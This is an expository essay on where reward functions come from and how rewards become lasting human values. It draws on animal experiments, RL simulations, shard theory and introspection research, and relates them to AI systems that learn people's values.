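Singh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated agent in a small grid of rooms that held two boxes. The agent could open a closed box and, if it acted at once, eat any food inside. Its fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, a sort of childhood, and held food only in the second half. A computer searched many possible reward functions for the ones that led to the highest fitness.

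An agent rewarded only for eating got no reward during childhood, so it learned nothing about boxes. The best reward functions also rewarded opening a box. An agent with one of these spent its childhood opening empty boxes, so when food appeared, it already knew how to get it. It had opened the boxes because doing so was rewarding, not to prepare for the future, since it had never come across food. This is roughly what people mean when they say a child plays for fun.

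The extra reward helps because the agent's life is short. With unlimited time, it could learn to open boxes from the food alone. The simulation shows that a reward for play can be useful, but not that human play evolved for this reason. The researchers also chose which reward functions the computer could consider. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a later simulation in which reward functions evolve in a population of agents that are born and die. Evolution stopped when food was too plentiful, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for ordinary ones. If something similar is true of people, the drives that mattered least for survival may vary most from person to person.

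### Hunger, thirst and balance

For bodily needs, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed a formula in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. The body works best at a certain level of water, sugar, warmth and so on. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from that level, and reward is the fall in the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

In a simple version, the drive is the square of the distance. An animal that is 6 units short of water has a drive of 36. A 2-unit drink cuts the shortage to 4 and the drive to 16, so the reward is 20. When the animal is 2 units short, the same drink takes the drive from 4 to 0, so the reward is 4. If the animal then drinks another 2 units, it overshoots by 2, the drive rises to 4, and the reward is −4.

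Could the animal earn rewards by making itself thirsty and then drinking? Going from 0 to 6 units short costs it 36, and drinking its way back earns 36, so it gains nothing. If later rewards count for less, it loses, because the cost comes first. With a discount rate γ below 1, the animal's return works out as

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The animal can't change D₀, so the only way to raise the return is to keep its future drives low. Seeking reward and keeping the body in balance come to the same thing.

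The formula is less successful at describing what animals expect. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine taught hungry rats to press a lever for food. He then let some of them eat until they were full and gave them back the lever, which no longer delivered food. The full rats pressed just as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after a test in which pressing did deliver food and they tasted it while full. Apparently they had to learn that food isn't worth much to them when they are full.

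The rats in the salt experiment didn't need this lesson and rushed towards the lever the first time they were short of salt. This may be because they were responding to a signal, while Balleine's rats had to judge whether an action was worth the effort and relied on their memory of its result. In any case, a change in the body's needs doesn't automatically change everything the animal has learned to pursue.

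### Inborn social drives

The neighbour's delight doesn't make up for any obvious shortage in the boy's body. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who hopes that human drives will suggest reward functions for AI, thinks the brain rewards such things directly. In *Social drives 1* (2025) he argues that people have dozens of innate drives, each a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain. He uses "reward" only for the signal these circuits produce, so when a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating causes, not the cheese.

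An inborn circuit can't contain the concept of a neighbour or a bicycle, so Byrnes has to explain how it could react to a neighbour who is pleased about a bicycle. His first example is a circuit that detects a big spider in view and makes the sight unpleasant. Evolution can build that circuit, but not one that detects a spider behind the sofa. If the circuit reacted only to the sight, a person could feel better by shutting their eyes, and would eventually learn not to worry about hidden spiders. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this by learning to predict when the circuit will fire and feeding the prediction back into it. Anything that resembles a visible spider closely enough, including the thought of a hidden one, then produces a real reward signal, in this case a negative one. In the same way, a person can feel a jolt of pleasure on realising that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment.

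Byrnes proposes a single social circuit whose effect depends on whether the brain treats someone as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: their liking or admiration feels good and their dislike feels bad |
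| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

Byrnes uses sympathy reward to explain both why people help others and why they sometimes don't. A woman who passes a man sleeping in the rain feels bad. She could relieve that feeling by helping him, but also by looking at her phone or deciding that he brought it on himself or is used to the cold. The same drive can therefore lead to kindness or to treating someone as less than a person. Byrnes thinks people often help anyway partly because of approval reward, since they enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion.

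Byrnes thinks approval reward also explains much else, including the desire for praise, the fear of blame, the pursuit of status and the following of norms. The reward is stronger when the approval comes from someone a person admires, which is why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Imagined approval also counts, so people can get a little of the reward at any moment by picturing how they look to others. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day without noticing, and he thinks the feeling is sometimes called pride. On his account, the boy with the bicycle gets both kinds of reward, because the neighbour is happy and is pleased with him in particular.

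There is good evidence that animals have some inborn social drives. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher who has argued since 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, gives several examples. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive a lonely mouse to seek company, much as thirst drives it to seek water. In young songbirds, dopamine cells respond to how close a note comes to the remembered song of an older bird. These error signals are much weaker when the bird sings to a mate. So a brain can produce rewards by comparing its performance with a learned standard, and those rewards can depend on who the animal is with.

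These findings make Byrnes's theory plausible, but they don't show that one circuit produces all four rewards in the table. Byrnes accepts that nobody has yet found the cells that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. The theory is also hard to test. When a reader asked about people who feel compassion for a wounded enemy, Byrnes replied that a person can go from seeing someone as an enemy to seeing them as a friend and back within a second or two, depending on what they notice. That may be true, but it lets the theory explain compassion and spite towards the same person equally well. The reader suggested measuring facial muscles to detect the switch. Byrnes doubted that this or almost any other psychology experiment would settle much, since there would always be several ways to explain the result.

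### Rewards that start out as nothing

Rigoli agrees that some rewards are innate, including social contact, because very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and cooperation with adults. But he argues that people also learn to value some outcomes for their own sake, even though those outcomes meant nothing to them at first. He calls these acquired incentives.

His main evidence comes from a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats saw a light and then got sugar water. The researchers next made the rats dislike sugar water by making them ill after they drank it. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that only turned on the light, and the rats pressed it. They can't have been hoping for sugar water, which they now disliked, or following an old habit, since they hadn't pressed the lever before. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the light for its own sake.

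In an experiment by Robert Rescorla (1980), rats learned that a light predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the light, without getting any food in this second stage. After Rescorla made the food undesirable, the rats stopped responding to the light but went on responding to the tone. The signal further removed from the food seemed to depend less on the food's value. If something similar happens in people, a man might stop caring about the praise that first drew him to repairing things and still love the smell of the shed where he works.

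In the temporal-difference theory, however, the light's high estimated value is enough to explain the lever-pressing, and the rats' reward function could be unchanged since birth. Rigoli finds this objection too strict. He thinks a stored estimate has become part of the reward function that guides an animal's choices if it makes the animal seek something when nothing else is on offer.

This is partly a disagreement about words. Byrnes also thinks that people come to want things as ends in themselves, but he calls them "desires" and keeps "reward" for the signal that trains them. The two readings do differ on how long the light should stay attractive. A stored estimate falls each time the light comes on and nothing good follows. With a learning rate of 0.2, ten such trials would take it from 1 to about 0.11. A real change in the reward function would not wear off this way. Rigoli reports that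 animals gradually stop working for signals that no longer lead to anything, which fits the stored estimate better. However, responses to a signal can return later or in a different place, and nobody has checked whether the same is true of acquired incentives.

Other people may influence what a person finds rewarding more than lights and tones do. Differences in physical surroundings are unlikely to explain on their own why people find such different things rewarding, as *Value Internalization* (2024) also argues. If parents give a child cake for passing an exam, passing exams may become rewarding in itself. Cadenas (2023) argues in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* that approval and disapproval have worked this way since early in human history.

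Rigoli thinks people can also acquire an incentive just by seeing someone else pursue it, which he calls imitative incentive learning. He considers a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek the best evidence for this. Children aged three to five got a small plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs didn't affect their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children had done to get them. When the children who had watched did another task for discs, their performance improved. Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end in themselves, because they had never come with anything the children already wanted.

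That conclusion seems too quick. A child who sees other children getting discs may want to be like them or resent missing out, and either reaction could come from an innate social drive. Rigoli considers a similar explanation for other kinds of imitation, where a child takes up a friend's game to get closer to the friend. It's also unclear how far his theory applies beyond discs and lights. He suggests that a person who has come to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to parents might work out that they all involve "respecting tradition" and start pursuing that in new situations. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has tested this.

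### Goals people set themselves

The pull of a new challenge is different again, because it fades once the challenge is over. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that people generate their own goals, and that they favour goals likely to go better than they currently expect. Reaching the chosen goal counts as a reward of 1 and everything else as 0. The attraction of a goal, U, is the sum of the prediction errors the agent can look forward to on the way there. Each forecast along the way is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel out except the first:

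U = V − V̂

V is the return the agent would actually get from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that return. Suppose a girl can already play one piano piece well, so V and V̂ are both 0.9 and U is 0. For a new piece, her estimate is 0.2, but with practice she would get 0.6, so its U is 0.4 and she chooses it. Once she knows what to expect from the new piece, its U also drops to 0 and she looks for another. Deciding that everything is wonderful wouldn't help her, because she would then expect it to be wonderful and nothing could surprise her.

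People obviously do replay their favourite pieces, so Gershman adds a weight α between 0 and 1:

αV + (1 − α)U

With α at 0.2, the old piece scores 0.18 and the new one 0.44. With α at 0.8, the old piece scores 0.72 and the new one 0.56. The girl would switch from the new piece to the old one once α rose above about 0.57.

Gershman cites a study by Chu and Schulz (2023) in which four- and five-year-olds saw some pencils hung on a wall within easy reach and others so high that they had to jump for them. When adults told the children to fetch a pencil, most took an easy one. When adults invited them to make a game of it, they tended to jump. In another study, people played a gambling game, and their recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they felt from moment to moment. Both results fit his proposal, but an innate drive to play would explain the jumping just as well.

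The proposal also doesn't explain how the agent can anticipate good surprises. The girl expects 0.2 from the new piece, so to know that she would really get 0.6, she needs a second forecast of where the first is too pessimistic. Gershman recognises that the agent must do this somehow, and he acknowledges that he hasn't yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and argue that a living agent typically has no true reward function apart from its current goals. A hungry rat in a maze prefers the paths that lead to food, but it prefers other paths when it is thirsty. This doesn't explain why thirst changes the rat's goal, and the obvious explanation is an innate drive. Gershman's theory needs a similar explanation for why pleasant surprises are attractive. Their attraction could well be one of the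 rewards that evolution selected, like the reward for opening boxes.

### Why praise moves one boy and not another

Suppose the neighbour is as delighted with a second boy, who shrugs and goes home. Byrnes would suspect that this boy has weaker social drives or doesn't care much for the neighbour. He generally attributes differences between adults from the same culture more to the strength of their innate drives than to their childhoods. He bases this mainly on research on heritability, which estimates how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic differences. Rigoli also allows for inborn differences, but his theory would explain the shrug by the boy's history. Perhaps praise never led to anything good at home, or nobody he watched seemed to want it. On Gershman's account, the boy may have shrugged because he had mended so many bicycles that he already knew exactly how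 pleased the neighbour would be.

Twin studies alone can't decide between Byrnes and Rigoli. Identical twins who grew up apart, one among mechanics and the other among musicians, might want approval equally but have learned to seek it in very different ways. Byrnes would then be right about how strongly they care, and Rigoli about what they care about. Byrnes also accepts that an inborn disposition can take effect by leading a child into certain experiences, so a highly heritable trait may still depend on learning.

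A more useful test would be to remove the original reward. If the first boy keeps mending bicycles for years after people stop thanking him, his desire to mend them looks like an acquired incentive. On Byrnes's account, the desire should fade unless some other reward supports it. But he also thinks that imagined approval is rewarding, and the boy can imagine a grateful neighbour whenever he likes, so researchers would have to remove the reward inside the brain. For example, they could teach mice that a sound predicts company, silence the cells that make company rewarding, and see whether the mice still press a lever to hear the sound. A few days of pressing would fit either theory, because stored estimates take time to fall. If the mice were still pressing after hundreds of sounds with no reward of any kind, that would count against Byrnes's account.

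Gershman's theory is easier to test in people. Researchers could measure how well someone expects to do at several tasks, let them choose freely, and see whether they abandon a task once their expectations become accurate, even if the reward stays the same. If they do, researchers could then check whether the α that fits a person's choices in one set of tasks also predicts their choices in another. Gershman also wants to know whether dopamine helps to select goals, which would require switching dopamine cells on or off in animals while they choose what to pursue.

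## How rewards become lasting values

At six, Ben sits next to Carla at lunch because she shares the biscuits her grandmother packs. Thirty years later, he drives two hours to help her move house. She hasn't shared biscuits with him since primary school, and he would be offended if someone suggested that they were the reason for his friendship.

This looks odd, because a stored estimate of reward fades once the reward stops. If Ben valued Carla's company only because it led to biscuits, he should have changed tables within a few weeks of the last biscuit. Other rewards may have taken over. Carla laughed at his jokes, and people may innately find it rewarding when a friend is pleased with them. Such rewards probably explain a large part of most friendships. But people also keep promises to the dead and follow rules when nobody checks, so some researchers have asked what a reward could leave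 behind after it stops. They have suggested a feeling, a trigger, an inner source of praise, and a way of dividing the world into categories.

### Concepts with feelings attached

Sotala argues that a learner has to group situations, because no two are identical and it could never reuse estimates stored separately for each one. It helps to group situations that lead to the same reward. If Ben can get a biscuit from Carla at lunch, on the bus and in her grandmother's kitchen, the concept "being with Carla" can cover all three. Sotala defines human values as concepts of this kind, which abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards and which the person comes to value for their own sake.

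He points to a program DeepMind published in 2015, which had learned to play 49 Atari games and grouped situations in a similar way. Its internal representations of Space Invaders screens were close together when the screens had similar expected scores, even if they looked different. Similar-looking screens with different expected scores were further apart.

Sotala then suggests that the brain stores the value of a concept at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling of thinking about it. When Carla's name appears on Ben's phone, he feels slightly happier without having to work out how much he values her. Two studies offer some evidence for this. In a 1995 study, high-school students' feelings about the images they associated with various health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. A 1996 survey found that Americans' feelings about nuclear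 power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview.

Feelings also spread backwards from an event to whatever leads up to it, much as value estimates do in the temporal-difference rule. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest going.

None of this shows that the feelings came from past rewards, or that they would last if the rewards stopped. Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which last after the original source of reward has gone, from instrumental values, which lose their appeal. But he gives no rule for which concepts become intrinsic values and which become instrumental ones, and his framework makes it hard to find one. In that framework, the brain constantly updates its value function, which he counts as a strength because it explains why values change. But the same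 updating should gradually remove the feeling attached to "being with Carla" once the biscuits stop.

### Sotala's value learner

An AI system built to Sotala's design would learn Ben's values in three steps. It would first map his sources of reward, such as food, relief from pain, emotions and moral intuitions, and perhaps the needs for competence, autonomy and close relationships that some psychologists consider universal. Sotala thinks the system could discover many of these itself, so researchers wouldn't have to list them all in advance. It would then map Ben's concepts and the feeling attached to each. Finally, it would use this map to predict how he would rank different outcomes, by a process similar to the brain's. If Ben were offered a job abroad, the system would have to combine his feelings about adventure, about Carla, and about living far from his ageing mother.

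Some possibilities would be too unfamiliar for the map. For those, the system would estimate how much reward Ben would get from living in such a world, and from that how much he would come to value it. This is risky, because an addictive drug could also give him a lot of reward, and he might well come to value it. Sotala's safeguard is that the system should judge its own actions by the person's present values. If Ben would now object to a machine rewriting his mind, the machine must not do it. That seems right, but the safeguard depends on how accurately the map represents Ben's present values.

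Ben's values will also conflict. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who describes moral reasoning as looking at a dilemma from different sides until one feels right. A system could predict where this process would end for Ben, but the result might depend on which dilemma he considered first, because an intuition that loses once may be weaker the next time. Sotala suggests that, if people's existing values allowed it, a system could use this effect to nudge them towards values that are easier to satisfy or to reconcile with other people's. The risk is that whoever chooses the order of the dilemmas also has some influence over which values people end up with.

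Sotala acknowledges that his account isn't specific enough to make new predictions and that it leaves out less emotional kinds of moral reasoning. It therefore would not have predicted that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments, which favour the best overall result. The brain may have several reward-learning mechanisms, and he hasn't worked out which of them his account describes. He bases values on liking instead of wanting because enjoyment seems closer to what matters to people than compulsion does, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

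The account also can't fully explain why people act against their own wishes. It can describe an addict's desire to quit as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user, but not why he takes the drug anyway. This is probably the most serious gap for a value learner, since people often need help most when they are doing something they wish they weren't.

### Influences that wait for their moment

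Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, uses a friendship as its example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain produces reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a lasting influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. Pope and Turner call this influence a shard, and they think human values are made of shards.

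The theory assumes three things about the brain. First, most of its circuits start out nearly random and learn what to do from experience. Second, they learn partly by predicting what the senses will pick up next, which gives the person a model of the world. Third, a fairly simple set of inborn reward circuits strengthens the thoughts that come before a reward.

On this account, six-year-old Ben has a shard that favours plans involving biscuits, and Carla appears in many of those plans. As her company becomes rewarding too, he develops another shard that favours plans involving her. At thirty-six, this shard prompts him to load the car when she asks for help, but it may be inactive for months if nothing reminds him of her. Sotala also lets feelings vary with context, but he still imagines a map that a system could consult to find out how much Carla matters. Pope and Turner's account needs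 no such overall measure, so Ben can care about her a great deal when she calls and still not think of calling her himself.

A shard makes a person favour plans about things in their model of the world, so Ben can want to see Carla without wanting the pleasure of seeing her. Supporters of the theory correctly point out that most people don't try to maximise their own pleasure, but this doesn't explain why the shard lasts. If reward strengthens a thought, the absence of reward should eventually weaken it. CHAI's example doesn't have this problem, because the friend can go on smiling for as long as the friendship lasts.

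The AI Alignment Forum essay *Shard theory* checks the theory against psychology and neuroscience, and finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. In a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. Colours that had previously earned money immediately caught their attention, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. So seeing something linked to past rewards can still influence people, at least in what they notice.

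But the essay argues that the theory leaves out conscious control. A thirsty man reaches for a juice box in the office fridge, remembers that it's a colleague's, and stops. People also get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans by watching or listening to others. Ben may have learned that friends help each other move house years before any of his friends had a house. Pope and Turner could answer that he only listened because an earlier shard favoured listening to his parents. That may be true, but if every exception can be explained by another shard, it's hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

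### Can genes reach a concept?

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a 2022 companion essay to shard theory, argues that genes can't easily build concern for friends into the brain, for much the same reason that Byrnes's spider circuit can't detect a spider behind the sofa. The cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable places, but the concept of a friend forms through experience and probably not in a predictable place. Even researchers who can inspect a whole trained neural network struggle to find the concept of a tree in it. So genes can make a smile rewarding, but Ben has to learn to care about Carla, which is why he needed the biscuits.

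Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this account gives genes far too small a role. Twin and adoption studies find genetic influences on nearly every reliably measurable value, including moral intuitions, religious belief and political views, which he puts at about 40% heritable. Growing up in the same household seems to matter surprisingly little. Heritability also often rises between childhood and adulthood, whereas Miller would expect it to fall if genes supplied a few simple rewards and people learned the rest from experience. He adds that evolution produced hearts even though the genome has no access to a finished heart either.

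The comparison with hearts fails because a heart forms in the same place in everyone, whatever they learn, but the concept of a friend doesn't. The heritability figures are harder to answer. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution had no reason to build mathematics into the brain. Genes could instead affect how well certain regions learn, or how their cells first connect. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* adds that the brain's innate rewards change as the body develops. For example, sex drive rises at puberty, so some genetic influences on what a person learns to value can start long after birth.

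Some of the heritability may also be learning under another name. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If identical twins' political views have a correlation of 0.6 and fraternal twins' views a correlation of 0.4, the heritability estimate is 40%. Suppose a certain gene makes children more receptive to religious parents and has no effect in secular homes. Identical twins in a religious home respond alike because either both have the gene or neither does, while fraternal twins may respond differently. This widens the gap between the two correlations, and the formula counts the whole effect as genetic even though it depends on a religious upbringing. Sasha Gusev,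 a leading critic of twin studies, makes this general point about genes and family environment in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*. The argument shows how the estimates could be misleading, but it doesn't establish how large the error is.

Miller's evidence counts strongly against the idea that everyone starts with the same rewards and learns in the same way. Pope and Turner may never have held that idea, and their theory can allow genes to change how strong a reward is or how fast a child learns from it. But the theory then fits any heritability figure, so twin studies can't support it or count against it.

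### Praise after the caregiver has gone

Perhaps Ben helps Carla because his mother praised him for being a good friend, not because of the biscuits. But his mother isn't there when he carries Carla's boxes down the stairs. *Value Internalization* proposes that a child learns to predict what a caregiver would reward, and that this prediction then works as a reward when the caregiver is absent.

They tested the idea only in simulation. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares that held three obstacles and a green square. Each move forward reduced its total reward by 0.045, and turning on the spot had no effect on it. A simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the green square. A four-move trip therefore earned 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, ignoring discounting. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. The same trip then lost 0.18, so the agent could do no better than stay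 where it was, and its visits to the green square soon fell to zero.

Other agents also stored the caregiver's rewards and used them to train a second network, which predicted the reward for any action in any state. The total reward for these agents was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the prediction takes over when the caregiver leaves. These agents went on reaching the green square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

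Predicted rewards also helped when agents that had trained with one obstacle moved to unfamiliar grids with five. Agents that kept learning from predicted rewards did better than those that kept their old policy. They did not do significantly worse than agents that learned from the caregiver's real rewards, although ten runs of each could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers had reason to expect this, because following a good policy requires getting a whole series of moves right, while predicting rewards only requires recognising a good move.

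In another version, closer to Ben and the boxes, a boulder blocked a second agent's path to the green square. The caregiver rewarded the first agent when the second reached the square, and the first agent learned to move the boulder. It kept helping after the caregiver left only when it had the internal reward model.

When the researchers trained the reward model on a twelfth of the data, the agents collected more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often, and some learned to go round in loops. The researchers also point out that a caregiver who mistakenly rewards an agent for moving the boulder may teach it that moving boulders is the goal. Similarly, if Ben's mother had praised him for handing over biscuits instead of for making Carla happy, he might have grown up willing to share biscuits but less willing to be generous in other ways.

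The internalised value lasts in these simulations because the reward model is designed to learn only while the caregiver is present, so the lack of rewards after the caregiver leaves doesn't change its predictions. If the caregiver stayed but stopped giving rewards, the model would learn to predict zero, and the behaviour should fade. If people learn this way, a value learned from a parent should be more likely to last if the parent dies than if the parent becomes indifferent to it. The researchers offer no data from people, so this would be worth testing.

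The indirect evidence is mixed. The researchers point out that cultures differ greatly in what people find rewarding, including whether they enjoy painfully spicy food. Sotala mentions possible evidence that people who live in a culture between the ages of 9 and 15 absorb its norms permanently, which would fit a reward model that learns in childhood and changes little afterwards. But if parents' praise were the main influence on children's values, siblings raised together should have more similar values than their genes would explain, and judging by Miller's figures, the extra similarity seems small. The theory could still be right if parents treat their children differently, or if much of the reward comes from friends and teachers.

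### Values in the questions people ask

A feeling, a shard and an internal reward all make some things more attractive than others. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that values can also lie in how a person divides up the possibilities before rating any of them.

Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings match that judgment. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might choose a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and that part of her still values the old way of life.

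In reinforcement learning, an agent estimates the value of each action in each state, so it needs a way to divide situations into states. Aronowitz calls this division the state space. A different state space can lead people to act differently even when their desires and beliefs stay the same. In another of her examples, Hamza cares about birds and needs new windows. He knows that birds avoid visibly coated glass, but he compares the windows only by whether they have one pane or two.

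Suppose, for example, that a coated window kills one bird a year and an uncoated one kills nine, and that 40% of the shop's single-pane windows and 50% of its double-pane windows are coated. A single-pane window then kills an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.8 birds a year, and a double-pane window kills 5.0. Hamza buys double-pane windows, but if he had compared coatings, he could have reduced the average to one bird per window a year.

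An engineer could choose an agent's state space to suit its rewards, by looking for the representation c with the highest value:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the agent can make with that representation, and C(c) is the cost of using it. A robot that trims a hedge maze needs a map that includes the height of the hedges, while one that walks through the maze needs only a floor plan. Someone could therefore guess each robot's task from its map, but the maps only reflect goals that the engineer had already chosen.

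Aronowitz thinks people are different, because their state spaces also come from their language, culture and past. In a 2018 study by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, and German often doesn't. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event at a turn. Aronowitz adds that memories are often slow to change, and that reorganising them whenever a person's values shifted would take a lot of effort. She found no study that tests whether people's past values survive in their state spaces.

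The study of French and German speakers supports only half of Aronowitz's argument. It shows that people's divisions don't all come from what they currently find rewarding, but it gives no reason to think that French speakers care more about corners. Masha's question about lunch might also be a leftover habit, like counting in the language she learned first. Aronowitz replies that such divisions are systematic and affect what people do, so a theory that leaves them out can't fully explain people's choices. She makes a stronger claim about Zaid, who picks up his brother's bird-watching categories without caring about birds. She thinks Zaid now has some reason to start caring, although she isn't sure that readers will find this intuitive. Many won't, because people learn all sorts of distinctions from their families without gaining a reason to care about the things they distinguish.

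Even so, a value learner would need to know how Hamza divides up the options. Without that, it might fail to predict which windows he would buy, even with a perfect record of his rewards and value estimates. If it saw only which windows he bought, it might conclude that he hardly cares about birds. If his categories are a mistake, he would want to hear about the coatings. If they show that he is half-hearted, as Aronowitz thinks they would if he kept ignoring what matters to birds, he might prefer to be left alone. Mentioning the coatings takes little effort, and his reaction would help the system tell which is the case.

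If Ben and Carla quarrelled for good, it would be harder for an AI system to find out, a year later, whether he still cared about her. Sotala's system would measure his feelings when he thinks of her, which might be nothing but anger. A shard could have no visible effect until he heard that she was in hospital. An internal reward might show only as slight satisfaction at keeping a secret of hers, even though she would never know he had kept it. Aronowitz would look at his plans, and Ben might still plan his summers around the week of her birthday. If the system asked him, he could sincerely answer that she meant nothing to him.

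## How well people know why they choose and what they will like

Ben may sincerely say that Carla means nothing to him and still be wrong. How much an AI system should trust his answers depends on what it asks. "Why did you drive two hours to help her move house?" is about the cause of a past choice, "Do you care about her?" is about a present preference, and "How would you feel if you never saw her again?" requires him to predict a feeling. Psychologists have tested these kinds of self-knowledge with different experiments, and people do much better on some than on others.

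### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

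Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling more than we can know* (1977) describes a study in which 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected "ocean" and "moon" to make them think of Tide. Eight word pairs of this kind doubled the rate of the expected answers on average, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

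People also reported influences that weren't there. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the extract more moving.

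Nisbett and Wilson then described some of these situations to people who hadn't taken part and asked them to guess what would happen. The guesses were very similar to the participants' mistaken reports. Nisbett and Wilson argued that the participants therefore had no special view of their own minds and explained their behaviour with general theories about what affects people. On this account, anyone could have applied the same theories, and the participants' explanations were right only when the theories were correct.

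Nisbett and Wilson point out limits to their studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong (although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports). Some people may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. The results show that people often fail to report a cause accurately when a researcher asks them shortly afterwards, not that they never can.

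### Was position the right answer?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers who denied that position influenced their choice of stockings may have been right. The shoppers looked at one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose they followed the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last one". Each pair would then replace the one before it, and the fourth would win. The rule doesn't use position, which only determines the order in which people look. They compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

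This explanation is incomplete, because people also said that the pair they chose was better, which was false, and they didn't mention any such rule. A philosopher's commentary on Newell and Shanks suggests that any reason they gave would have been wrong, because there is no good reason to prefer one of four identical things. That makes such cases a poor test of introspection, as dim light would be for colour vision. The *Rabbit, Run* study has a different problem. To know what the crib passage added, a student would have to compare the extract with a version she hadn't read, which introspection can't do. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) generalises the complaint about the stockings, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself and then blame introspection for missing the causes.

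The distinction between immediate and remote causes matters for value learning. Newell and Shanks give the example of someone who orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy, and who thinks so because her mother told her it was full of iron. She can explain her order even if she has forgotten what her mother said. Similarly, the biscuits may be the remote cause of Ben's drive to Carla's house, which he can't discover by introspection, but he may still be right that he went because she is his friend. Asking Ben would therefore tell a system little about his history of rewards, even if he had excellent insight into his current reasons.

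Newell and Shanks set four conditions for a fair test of what people know about their choices. The answers shouldn't depend on things that don't affect the choice itself, such as a wish to please the researcher. The question should be about something relevant to the choice, and researchers should ask it during the choice or soon after. People should also have the same cues when they answer as when they chose.

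Some evidence of poor insight looks weaker by these standards. In a 1972 study, 13 stockbrokers rated how much weight they gave to various facts about a company, and their ratings correlated at only 0.34 with the weights that best fitted their decisions. But in such studies, people usually give their ratings only once, after a long series of judgments. When Lagnado and colleagues (2006) had people rate how much they relied on each clue every time they made a prediction, the ratings agreed strongly with the predictions.

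Recognising one's own priorities also seems easier than stating them. Harries and colleagues (2000) studied doctors who had decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they showed each doctor bar charts of the weights behind 12 doctors' decisions, including the doctor's own, and asked which three were closest to how that doctor decided. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

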